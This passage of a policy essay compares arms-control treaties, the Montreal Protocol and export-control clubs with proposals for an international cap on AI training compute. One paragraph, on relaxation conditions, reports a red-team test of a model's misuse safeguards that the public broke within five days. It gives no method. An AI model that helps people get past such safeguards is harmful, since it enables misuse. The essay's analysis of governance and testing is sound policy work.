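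A compute agreement could copy the identifiers quite easily, since Belfield's chip registry is much the same idea. It could also copy START's counting rule by treating every large cluster as if it trained models all the time. With the usual assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so they would count as one run above the common reporting threshold even if they were only used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would then need to know only the number of chips.

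Chips have valuable commercial uses other than training. An air force loses little if the rules overstate what a missile carries, but a cloud company would lose a lot of business under a limit that treated all its work as training. Inspectors could try to count actual use instead, but it changes much faster than the number of warheads on missiles. Loading extra warheads onto a missile force takes months or years, whereas a data centre can switch from serving customers to training within a day.

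### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging American non-compliance (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

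That day Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and asked for a new treaty, DW reported. Within hours, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. This shows that restraint can continue for a while after a treaty ends, though neither country can now send inspectors to check.

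The main dispute is over what a new treaty should cover. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, complained that New START did not cover Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. He called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China refused to join, saying that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, welcomed the aim of a better treaty but argued for extending the old limits in the meantime. She had also warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both began to expand their arsenals.

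Six months after the expiry there was still no dialogue on arms control, and a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

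China would probably make a similar argument about compute and ask the United States to cut first. The American objection could also recur, because a treaty between two countries becomes less attractive to both as a third catches up. Other countries could catch up in AI much faster than China did in nuclear weapons, so a US-Chinese agreement should specify what happens when one of them approaches the limit.

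### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious than the treaties that came later. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

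Both objections would come up again over AI. A rival will not readily give up its programme while the leader keeps its advantage until a later stage, and neither superpower wants to lose its veto. The MIRI draft avoids the second objection by giving both the United States and China a veto, but this makes inspections weak. It partly avoids the first. Everybody could train up to the same limit, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, but American companies would keep the larger models they had already trained.

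Baruch had an advantage in 1946 because there was no commercial nuclear power industry. An international owner for advanced AI today would have to take over some of the world's most valuable companies, and data centres on which many other businesses depend.

### The NPT bargain

The NPT, in force since 1970, left ownership with national governments and required less of them. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. They promise not to help other states get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

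The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, but its subject is narrow. It does not regulate reactor safety, conventional weapons or even missiles. This narrowness helps to explain the large membership. Most states had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little by signing and gained some assurance about their neighbours. The nuclear powers needed almost everyone to join, since any industrial country that stayed out might build a bomb or sell the means to build one. A pact on dangerous AI models could gain members in the same way without becoming a comprehensive global regime.

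The weakest part of the NPT bargain is the promise to disarm, which has no deadline. Non-nuclear states have complained about this for decades, and countries without frontier AI companies would have the same complaint if a pact offered them only vague future access. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the parties' five-yearly review conference deadlocked over Iran in 2026, and that regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. The treaty survives these failures because its main obligations don't need renewing. An AI agreement whose limits depended on regular consensus would be more fragile.

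### Safeguards, Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA audits nuclear material much as an accountant audits money. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors compare the plutonium that a plant's records say it should hold with the amount measured, and a difference near zero suggests that nothing is missing. The IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so the inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

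Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material, because an inspector can count them exactly. Model weights are much harder, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a physical difference between peaceful and military material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90%. No comparable measurement separates a model that helps a vaccine researcher from one that helps a terrorist, and the same model may help both.

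Iraq, which had joined the NPT, exposed a different weakness: the IAEA had mostly been checking whether declared material was where Iraq said it was. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the buildings Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work in other buildings at the same site.

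In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, under which states declare far more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. States choose whether to accept the protocol, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined. A chip registry alone would repeat the earlier mistake of relying on what states declare. Computation leaves no traces that inspectors could wipe from a surface, but a large secret data centre would need a great deal of electricity, which could help inspectors find it.

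Inspectors did find the problem in North Korea, where their samples suggested in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, suspended the decision a day before it took effect, and left in January 2003, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, more than three years after leaving. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still has the weapons. A country could also leave a compute agreement and keep its chips, unless the agreement required it to hand them over, as the MIRI draft does. Other countries would have less time to respond than they had with North Korea, because a country with enough chips could finish a large training run in a few months.

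### Montreal's treatment of outsiders

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so non-parties risked losing customers as well as supplies. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. A similar clause in a compute agreement would suit Taiwan, which could hardly sign one.

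The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on AI from non-parties would have the same difficulty. Customs officers can stop a chip, and regulators can block a foreign AI service, but nobody can reliably tell whether a forbidden model helped write a piece of software or design a drug.

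The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only when at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it, so early members did not have to act almost alone. A two-thirds threshold would work poorly for compute because, on Epoch AI's figures, the United States would meet it by itself and all other countries together could not. A better rule for AI would name the states that have to join before the treaty takes effect.

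Almost every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett's theory gives good reason to credit the trade measures for this, but rich countries also paid poorer countries' costs and gave them ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies also developed substitutes that they could sell at a profit. The substitutes are the biggest difference from AI, because a government that gives up advanced models has no nearly equivalent product to buy instead.

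### How an agreement would end

A ban on CFCs can be permanent, but most supporters of a cap on AI training expect to raise it some day, and they have little precedent to follow. Finke examined the exit terms of these treaties and several others, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified when the whole treaty would end because its purpose had been met. The clauses mostly cover fixed terms and states that want to leave early.

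| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936 or later | Two years, ending it for all parties | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then made indefinite | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, though many parties dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
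| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months | Expired in 2026 |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

Finke's own proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that no party can remotely switch off another's chips. A "relaxation condition" is an event that allows the cap to rise. Finke judges these conditions above all by accuracy, or whether they show that the danger has really fallen. He gives less weight to whether they preserve national sovereignty, whether everyone can verify them and whether earlier treaties used them.

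By these standards, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify but inaccurate, and companies could prepare for a burst of training as the date approached. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that lifting the cap was safe, because models under the cap might be safe when larger ones were not. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an accident. A technical test would be more accurate, but nobody knows how to write one. Finke describes a test of safeguards against misuse in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

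Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The parties would set up an organisation to propose, within five years, conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. This follows the ozone treaties, in which states agreed in 1985 to do research and set binding limits two years later, except that Finke would impose the cap from the start. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for another two years or let it end.

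This plan is risky because the cap expires by default. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume the race only has to reject every proposal and wait. It would be safer for the cap to continue until the parties agreed to raise it, although some governments might then refuse to sign. New START is a discouraging example, since both sides said they wanted limits of some kind and still let the treaty expire without a replacement.

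Finke would also let a party leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. The United States had a similar motive for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states that were not party to it. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically compete.

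Four months is a sensible period for a party that withdraws, but rather short for the remaining parties. The United States could spend that time preparing code and data, then begin a huge training run in data centres it already owned, while China would have only the same four months to react. The naval powers' 1936 treaty provided a more limited remedy by allowing members to exceed its limits if an outsider did so. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its plans, Britain, France and the United States used this provision to raise the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. A similar clause for AI would let members match an outsider's training run without dissolving their agreement, but they would need to find out about the run before it finished.

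## Case histories: suppliers' clubs and export-control regimes

The first three phases of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would not need a treaty, and most international controls on sensitive exports have operated without one. Since 1949 exporting states have coordinated through suppliers' clubs, in which each government applies a common control list through its own laws. The four clubs that exist today cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological goods, missiles, and conventional arms.

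### How a club handles an order

Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders 20 frequency changers from a German manufacturer. These devices control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges that enrich uranium.

A manufacturer that wants to export a product first checks whether it is on the suppliers' common list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), for example, controls frequency changers that can run at 600 hertz or more and meet a few other specifications. Entries have to be this precise so that exporters and customs officers can tell whether a product is listed, but the precision makes the list slow to maintain. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026), which contains the group's account of itself, describes a full review that began in 2010, took three years and produced 54 amendments.

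If the product is on the list, the manufacturer applies to the German government for a licence. Germany alone decides, since the NSG never votes on individual sales. If Germany refuses, it notifies the other members. If the buyer then tries a Japanese manufacturer, a "no-undercut" rule requires Japan to consult Germany before approving the same or a similar sale. Japan can still approve the sale afterwards.

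The buyer might instead ask for a model that reaches only 550 hertz and is therefore not on the list. Catch-all controls exist for this case. Under the *Guidelines for Transfer* of the missile club, the MTCR, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if its government has warned that they may be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that knows they are meant for this must tell the government. The MTCR required catch-all controls from 2003 and the NSG adopted them in 2004. However, the *Missile Technology FAQs* from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, explain that the no-undercut rule does not apply to catch-all refusals, although many countries take them into account. Japan could therefore sell the 550-hertz model without consulting anyone.

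An order for AI chips could go through the same steps, because a chip has a model number and a known performance. Renting is harder to control this way, because a customer who rents chips in a foreign data centre imports nothing. No customs officer sees the transaction, and a licensing office would learn of it only if the law required the cloud company to report it.

| Club | What prompted it | Members | Common list | Power over another member's sale |
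|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–94) | The Cold War | 17 at the end | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods | Any member could veto it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | India's 1974 nuclear test | 48, including Russia and China | Nuclear equipment and related dual-use goods | Consultation after a refusal |
| Australia Group (1985) | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment for making weapons from them | Consultation after a refusal |
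| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | The spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | 35, including Russia but not China | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Consultation after a refusal |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | The end of CoCom | 42, including Russia but not China | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | None, but members report some undercuts |

All five clubs decided by consensus. None is based on a treaty, so their rules bind companies only through national law. The European Union also writes the clubs' dual-use lists into a regulation that binds all 27 of its members.

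### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the strictest of the clubs. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia, and they agreed on a list of items to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to one of these countries had to request an exception, which any other member could block. Governments accepted this partly because they shared an enemy and partly because the United States was defending most of them.

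Even so, CoCom depended on exporters to describe their goods honestly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. The companies described the equipment as simpler models that CoCom allowed. A former employee of a Japanese trading firm reported the sale in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

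The contract was worth about $17 million. After the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A year later Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred both parent companies from most federal contracts. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is uncertain, because its submarines had already been getting quieter. CoCom could not punish anyone, so the heaviest punishment came from one powerful member, the United States, acting alone. A chip coalition would probably rely on American penalties in the same way, which would make it hard to enforce the rules against American companies.

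CoCom also cost its members money. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by a panel of the US National Academies, estimated that national-security export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, roughly 0.2% of its output, and eliminated 188,000 jobs. About $5.9 billion of that was lost sales to other Western countries, where buyers could avoid slow American licensing by choosing another supplier. The estimate did not account for any defence savings from denying technology to the Soviet Union. But it suggests that a compute coalition should make trade between members easy, as the MIRI draft does for chips with its presumption of approval.

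In November 1993 the members agreed to close CoCom because its East-West focus no longer made sense, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its successor's lists did not take effect until November 1996. In the meantime, the former members agreed to keep applying CoCom's lists through their own laws. Export controls can outlast the agreement that created them because a government needs only its own licensing office to apply them. Inspections under New START could not continue after the treaty because they needed the other side's permission.

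### Nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The group included France, a supplier that had not joined the NPT. In 1978 it published a "trigger list" of equipment made specially for nuclear use. Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country.

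The group was then inactive until 1991. During those years Iraq bought dual-use goods that were not on the list and used them to build equipment that was on it. In 1992 the members added a second list for dual-use goods and a system for telling each other which exports they had refused. They also stopped new sales of trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states that had not accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In each case the members tightened the rules after someone had exploited them. If the members of a compute agreement took 14 years to notice a missing category of goods, the agreement would be useless for most of that time.

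The NSG adopted catch-all controls in 2004, a few months after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. Khan had taken centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. For Libya, the network ordered thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory and shipped them through front companies in Dubai. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were all outside the NSG. But Khan also used engineers and suppliers in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, which were members, so admitting more countries would not have been enough to stop the network.

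AI chips are less vulnerable to this kind of evasion in one respect. A competent machine shop can make many centrifuge parts, but nobody could use a few imported machine tools to secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips. A network like Khan's could still buy finished chips through front companies and resell them, which is why Belfield's registry would track each chip after its first sale.

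India's case shows that a suppliers' club can make an exception for an outsider that becomes important. India never joined the NPT, so the 1992 rule barred it from buying reactors and fuel. The United States wanted closer relations with India and persuaded the NSG to exempt it in 2008. India separated its civil and military nuclear facilities, accepted safeguards on the civil ones, and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allowed sales to the safeguarded facilities.

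Supporters could point out that more of India's reactors came under inspection than before. Critics replied that India had received the main benefit of the NPT without giving up its weapons. The exception named only India, so Pakistan could not qualify by taking the same steps. China had joined the NSG in 2004 but still built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement predating its membership covered them. Other members objected but had no way to stop the sale.

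A chip coalition would face similar pressure to exempt a rich customer or a useful ally. It could limit the damage by publishing conditions that any country could meet. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the NSG has refused both India's and Pakistan's applications because they are outside the NPT, so India can buy under the group's rules but has no say in them.

### Missiles and drones

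The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. According to the MTCR's website, members should export these systems only on rare occasions and may never export factories for making them. The MIRI draft similarly treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips.

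The Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of up to 1,000 kilometres, was an early test of the MTCR. Argentina was developing it with Egypt, using money from Iraq and technology from European companies. Western governments pressured the suppliers, and in 1988 American officials arrested people trying to smuggle rocket materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew, Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s, and in 1993 Argentina joined the MTCR. The export controls probably helped end the project, because it depended heavily on foreign parts. But Argentina was also short of money, and its new president wanted better relations with the United States.

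The founders wrote the limits for missiles, but the limits also restrict sales of large surveillance and attack drones. In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules for some drones. It did not get the consensus it needed, and in 2020 it decided alone to treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that the Biden administration kept this policy. In January 2025 the administration also allowed more flexibility on missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*.

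In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The reason was largely commercial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official said the policy would stop the United States from losing the market to Turkey and China. Turkey has been a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) since 1997. China is not a member, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. The American complaint was therefore about competitors both inside and outside the regime.

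CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further, arguing that supplying more capable American missiles and drones to chosen countries would now improve security. Former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for ballistic missiles. His worry is reasonable, because another member can now cite the American example to justify reinterpreting a rule that costs it sales. Chip companies would make the same commercial argument as soon as a foreign competitor offered a product nearly as good.

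### Two clubs of 42 countries

The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement each have 42 member countries (the Australia Group also includes the EU), and many of the same governments belong to both. But Russia belongs to Wassenaar and not to the Australia Group, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of a club's size from the effect of one hostile member.

The Australia Group began after UN investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries introduced export controls, but the controls differed and buyers tried to get around them, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their rules. Members now require licences to export 89 chemicals that can be made into weapons, as well as certain pathogens and equipment.

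The Australia Group's members agreed to add items to these lists in July 2025 and updated them again in June 2026, when they also discussed the risks and benefits of AI (Australia Group (2026)). The lists already control the materials and equipment that someone would need to act on an AI model's advice about making a pathogen. A narrow AI pact could therefore build on them, although China would have to cooperate from outside the group.

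The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom and is much looser. Its 33 founders included Russia and several other former members of the Soviet bloc, and its rules state that it is not directed against any country. When one member refuses a sale, the others do not have to refuse it too. If a member approves a sensitive sale that another has refused within the last three years, it only has to notify the others within 60 days, by which time the goods may already have left.

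The difference from CoCom became clear in 2018, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) recounts that the machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the United States could not veto the sale and had to persuade the Dutch government to withhold a licence. The Dutch never approved the export. Under CoCom's rules, the United States could have blocked the sale without private pressure.

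Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has also had trouble updating its list. Russia has repeatedly vetoed additions that could restrict its military. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 members still agreed to revise entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and to remove some temperature sensors and underwater lights. These changes were modest at a time when governments were trying to control quantum computers and new chipmaking tools.

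The best explanation for the deadlock at Wassenaar is that a country under sanctions will not vote for controls on goods it wants to buy. Size alone does not explain it, since the Australia Group has the same number of countries and can still add items to its list. The comparison is imperfect, because Wassenaar's list covers many more commercial products and more of what Russia needs for its war.

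The other members get around the veto by discussing a proposed control in Wassenaar and then adopting it in their own laws. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that governments have done this for quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing. In May 2025, the EU's member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, so the Commission could add those items to the EU list (European Commission 2025). Outside Wassenaar, governments also agreed to some controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

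Under a more formal solution, called "Wassenaar minus one", the other members would continue without Russia. *Export Controls Beyond Security* takes the popularity of such ideas as a sign that broad agreement on export controls is becoming unworkable, and adds that Russia has reportedly used the club's information exchanges for spying. SIPRI is more optimistic, observing that proposals for a replacement have made little progress and that the clubs still function. It worries more that controls aimed at particular countries will make outsiders less willing to follow the common lists.

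American support for Wassenaar has also weakened. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. That is a problem for a chip coalition, because the United States would have to lead it and would need experts who know their foreign counterparts.

The designers of a compute agreement might try to avoid another deadlock by letting a large majority update the control list. This would help if the objector were a minor supplier, but it would achieve little if the objector were one of the five countries that Belfield considers essential. If the Netherlands were outvoted, for example, the Dutch government could still refuse to require a licence for ASML's machines.

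### Intercepting shipments

A licensing office can refuse a sale, but it can't stop smugglers who never apply for a licence. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a ship off Yemen and found North Korean Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. The United States soon let the ship go, because no law prohibited Yemen from buying the missiles.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May, with ten other countries. Governments join by endorsing a short statement of principles. They undertake to search suspicious ships and aircraft in their own territory, and ships flying their flag elsewhere, as far as existing law allows. Over 100 countries have endorsed the principles, though China and India have not. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or control list, and it takes no collective decisions, so no participant can veto an operation by the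 others. The United States added legal force by signing separate boarding agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered.

In October 2003 the German owner of a ship called the BBC China agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts from the Khan network on their way to Libya. Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative with the interception, but others said the operation had been separate. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so it is hard to tell how much the initiative has added to what their intelligence services and navies would have done anyway.

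This model could help stop large shipments of smuggled chips. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, which together weigh about 160 tonnes. But a smuggler could divide them into many small consignments, and officials would need good intelligence to know which ones to open. As happened off Yemen, they would also have to release the shipment unless it broke some country's law. Intercepting ships would not help against stolen model weights.

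### The view from outside

Countries outside the clubs have long complained that exporters write rules for everyone in private. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2008) described early doubts about the legitimacy of the Australia Group, which worked informally and somewhat secretively and looked like a Western club. In 2022 China's foreign ministry said the regimes were still not inclusive or transparent enough, and accused certain countries of trying to turn them into a new CoCom.

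The clubs reply that they do not stop legitimate trade. The NSG's members acknowledge the complaint that outsiders have no part in making the rules, but contend that few NPT parties have ever been refused an order for listed goods and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The MTCR's members emphasise that a licence requirement is not a ban and that they are not targeting peaceful space programmes. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called the arrangement's control lists a "public good" that any country may use. The secretariat also holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside the arrangement.

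This is a better answer on access to goods than on who makes the rules, since outsiders can read the lists but cannot vote on them. The NSG's low number of refusals also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Still, many outsiders evidently find the lists useful. Albania and Montenegro formally undertook to follow the Australia Group's rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015, and China has copied some Wassenaar entries into its own export controls.

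Export-control clubs can successfully admit their critics. India was suspicious of the clubs for decades but joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China has been harder to admit. It applied to the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it because they were concerned about its exports. SIPRI also lists stalled Chinese applications to the Australia Group and Wassenaar, although a diplomat told The Star that China never applied to Wassenaar. Some Wassenaar members wanted China to join as early as 2000, when the American official William Reinsch told senators that they saw China as "an important market, not a threat".

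SIPRI suggests reconsidering Chinese membership to give China more reason to align its controls with everyone else's. But China could then veto new controls on chips, and would have at least as much reason as Russia to do so. Belfield's agreement avoids this problem because a country could qualify for chips without having a vote. The existing clubs offer much less, since a country that adheres to the NSG's guidelines gains no privileges and even full members of the MTCR have no right to buy one another's technology.

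Refusing to sell also encourages the buyer to develop its own supply. In 1992 the United States, citing the MTCR, sanctioned the Indian and Russian space agencies over a deal for liquid-hydrogen rocket engines. Russia then sold India finished engines but withheld the technology to make them. India first flew a rocket successfully with its own engine of this kind in January 2014. Supporters of export controls can fairly point to the delay of more than 20 years, but India ended up with an engine that no foreign government could withhold.

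The Star reports that exclusion from Wassenaar is seen in China as humiliating and has helped motivate self-reliance in military technology. China would have wanted its own weapons industry anyway, so the effect of exclusion is hard to measure. China also has far more money to spend on AI chips than India had for rocket engines, and a large domestic market for them. Delaying China by even a few years might still be valuable to a coalition that used the time to negotiate limits.

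Since 2023, China has also used export controls itself, restricting exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them, first in response to American technology controls and later to tariffs. According to SIPRI, this has given Beijing much more detailed knowledge of which foreign companies depend on Chinese supplies. Members of a coalition that withheld chips from China would need to find other sources of those minerals or accept that China could interrupt their factories.

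## Statistical studies: whether treaties and control regimes change what states do

Case histories can explain how one treaty or suppliers' club worked, but not how typical it was, so political scientists have compared large numbers of states and agreements. Their main difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join, and tend to join those they already intend to comply with. This selection problem can make an ineffective treaty look very effective.

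Suppose that 20 of 100 states are considering a nuclear weapon, and that half of those 20 will start a programme whether or not they join a treaty against it. All 80 uninterested states join, and so do 10 of the 20 interested ones. Five of the 90 members then start programmes (about 6%), compared with five of the 10 outsiders (50%). Outsiders are nine times as likely to start a programme, although the treaty has not stopped anybody. A researcher who knew which states were interested could compare only those 20 and would find the same rate inside and outside the treaty, but governments hide such intentions.

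### The average treaty

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and co-authors published the first systematic review of this evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman's own summary, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, describes a search of 24,096 records that found 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

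*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties have generally achieved their aims, but finds no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with success was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

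Some treaties appeared to do harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is.

The averages are less informative than they seem because they mix the size of each effect with the precision of its estimate. To combine studies of trade flows with studies of child labour, the reviewers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, would have a Z-statistic of 4. An arms treaty that cuts weapons programmes by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points, would have a Z-statistic of only 1.5, below the usual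 cutoff of about 2 for statistical significance. The arms treaty may well matter more, but its effect is harder to estimate precisely because there is far less data on weapons programmes than on trade. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack enough rigorous studies.

The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes START and New START and would exclude a purely US-Chinese pact. Its result for security treaties is a good reason not to assume that a compute treaty would work, but weak evidence that one would fail.

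The finding on enforcement is also hard to apply to security, where treaties seldom spell out penalties. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, but a much smaller share of the security and environmental agreements do. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of a treaty on purpose, with everyone understanding that it could still happen, and gives the NPT as a striking example. A researcher who looked only for penalties in the text would classify the NPT as unenforced, even though governments have imposed sanctions over suspected weapons programmes.

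Oversight probably matters more for arms control than the review's average suggests. In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The other parties have to punish violations themselves, but they learn from inspections when to do so. A chip registry would likewise be of little use if nobody was willing to cut off a violator.

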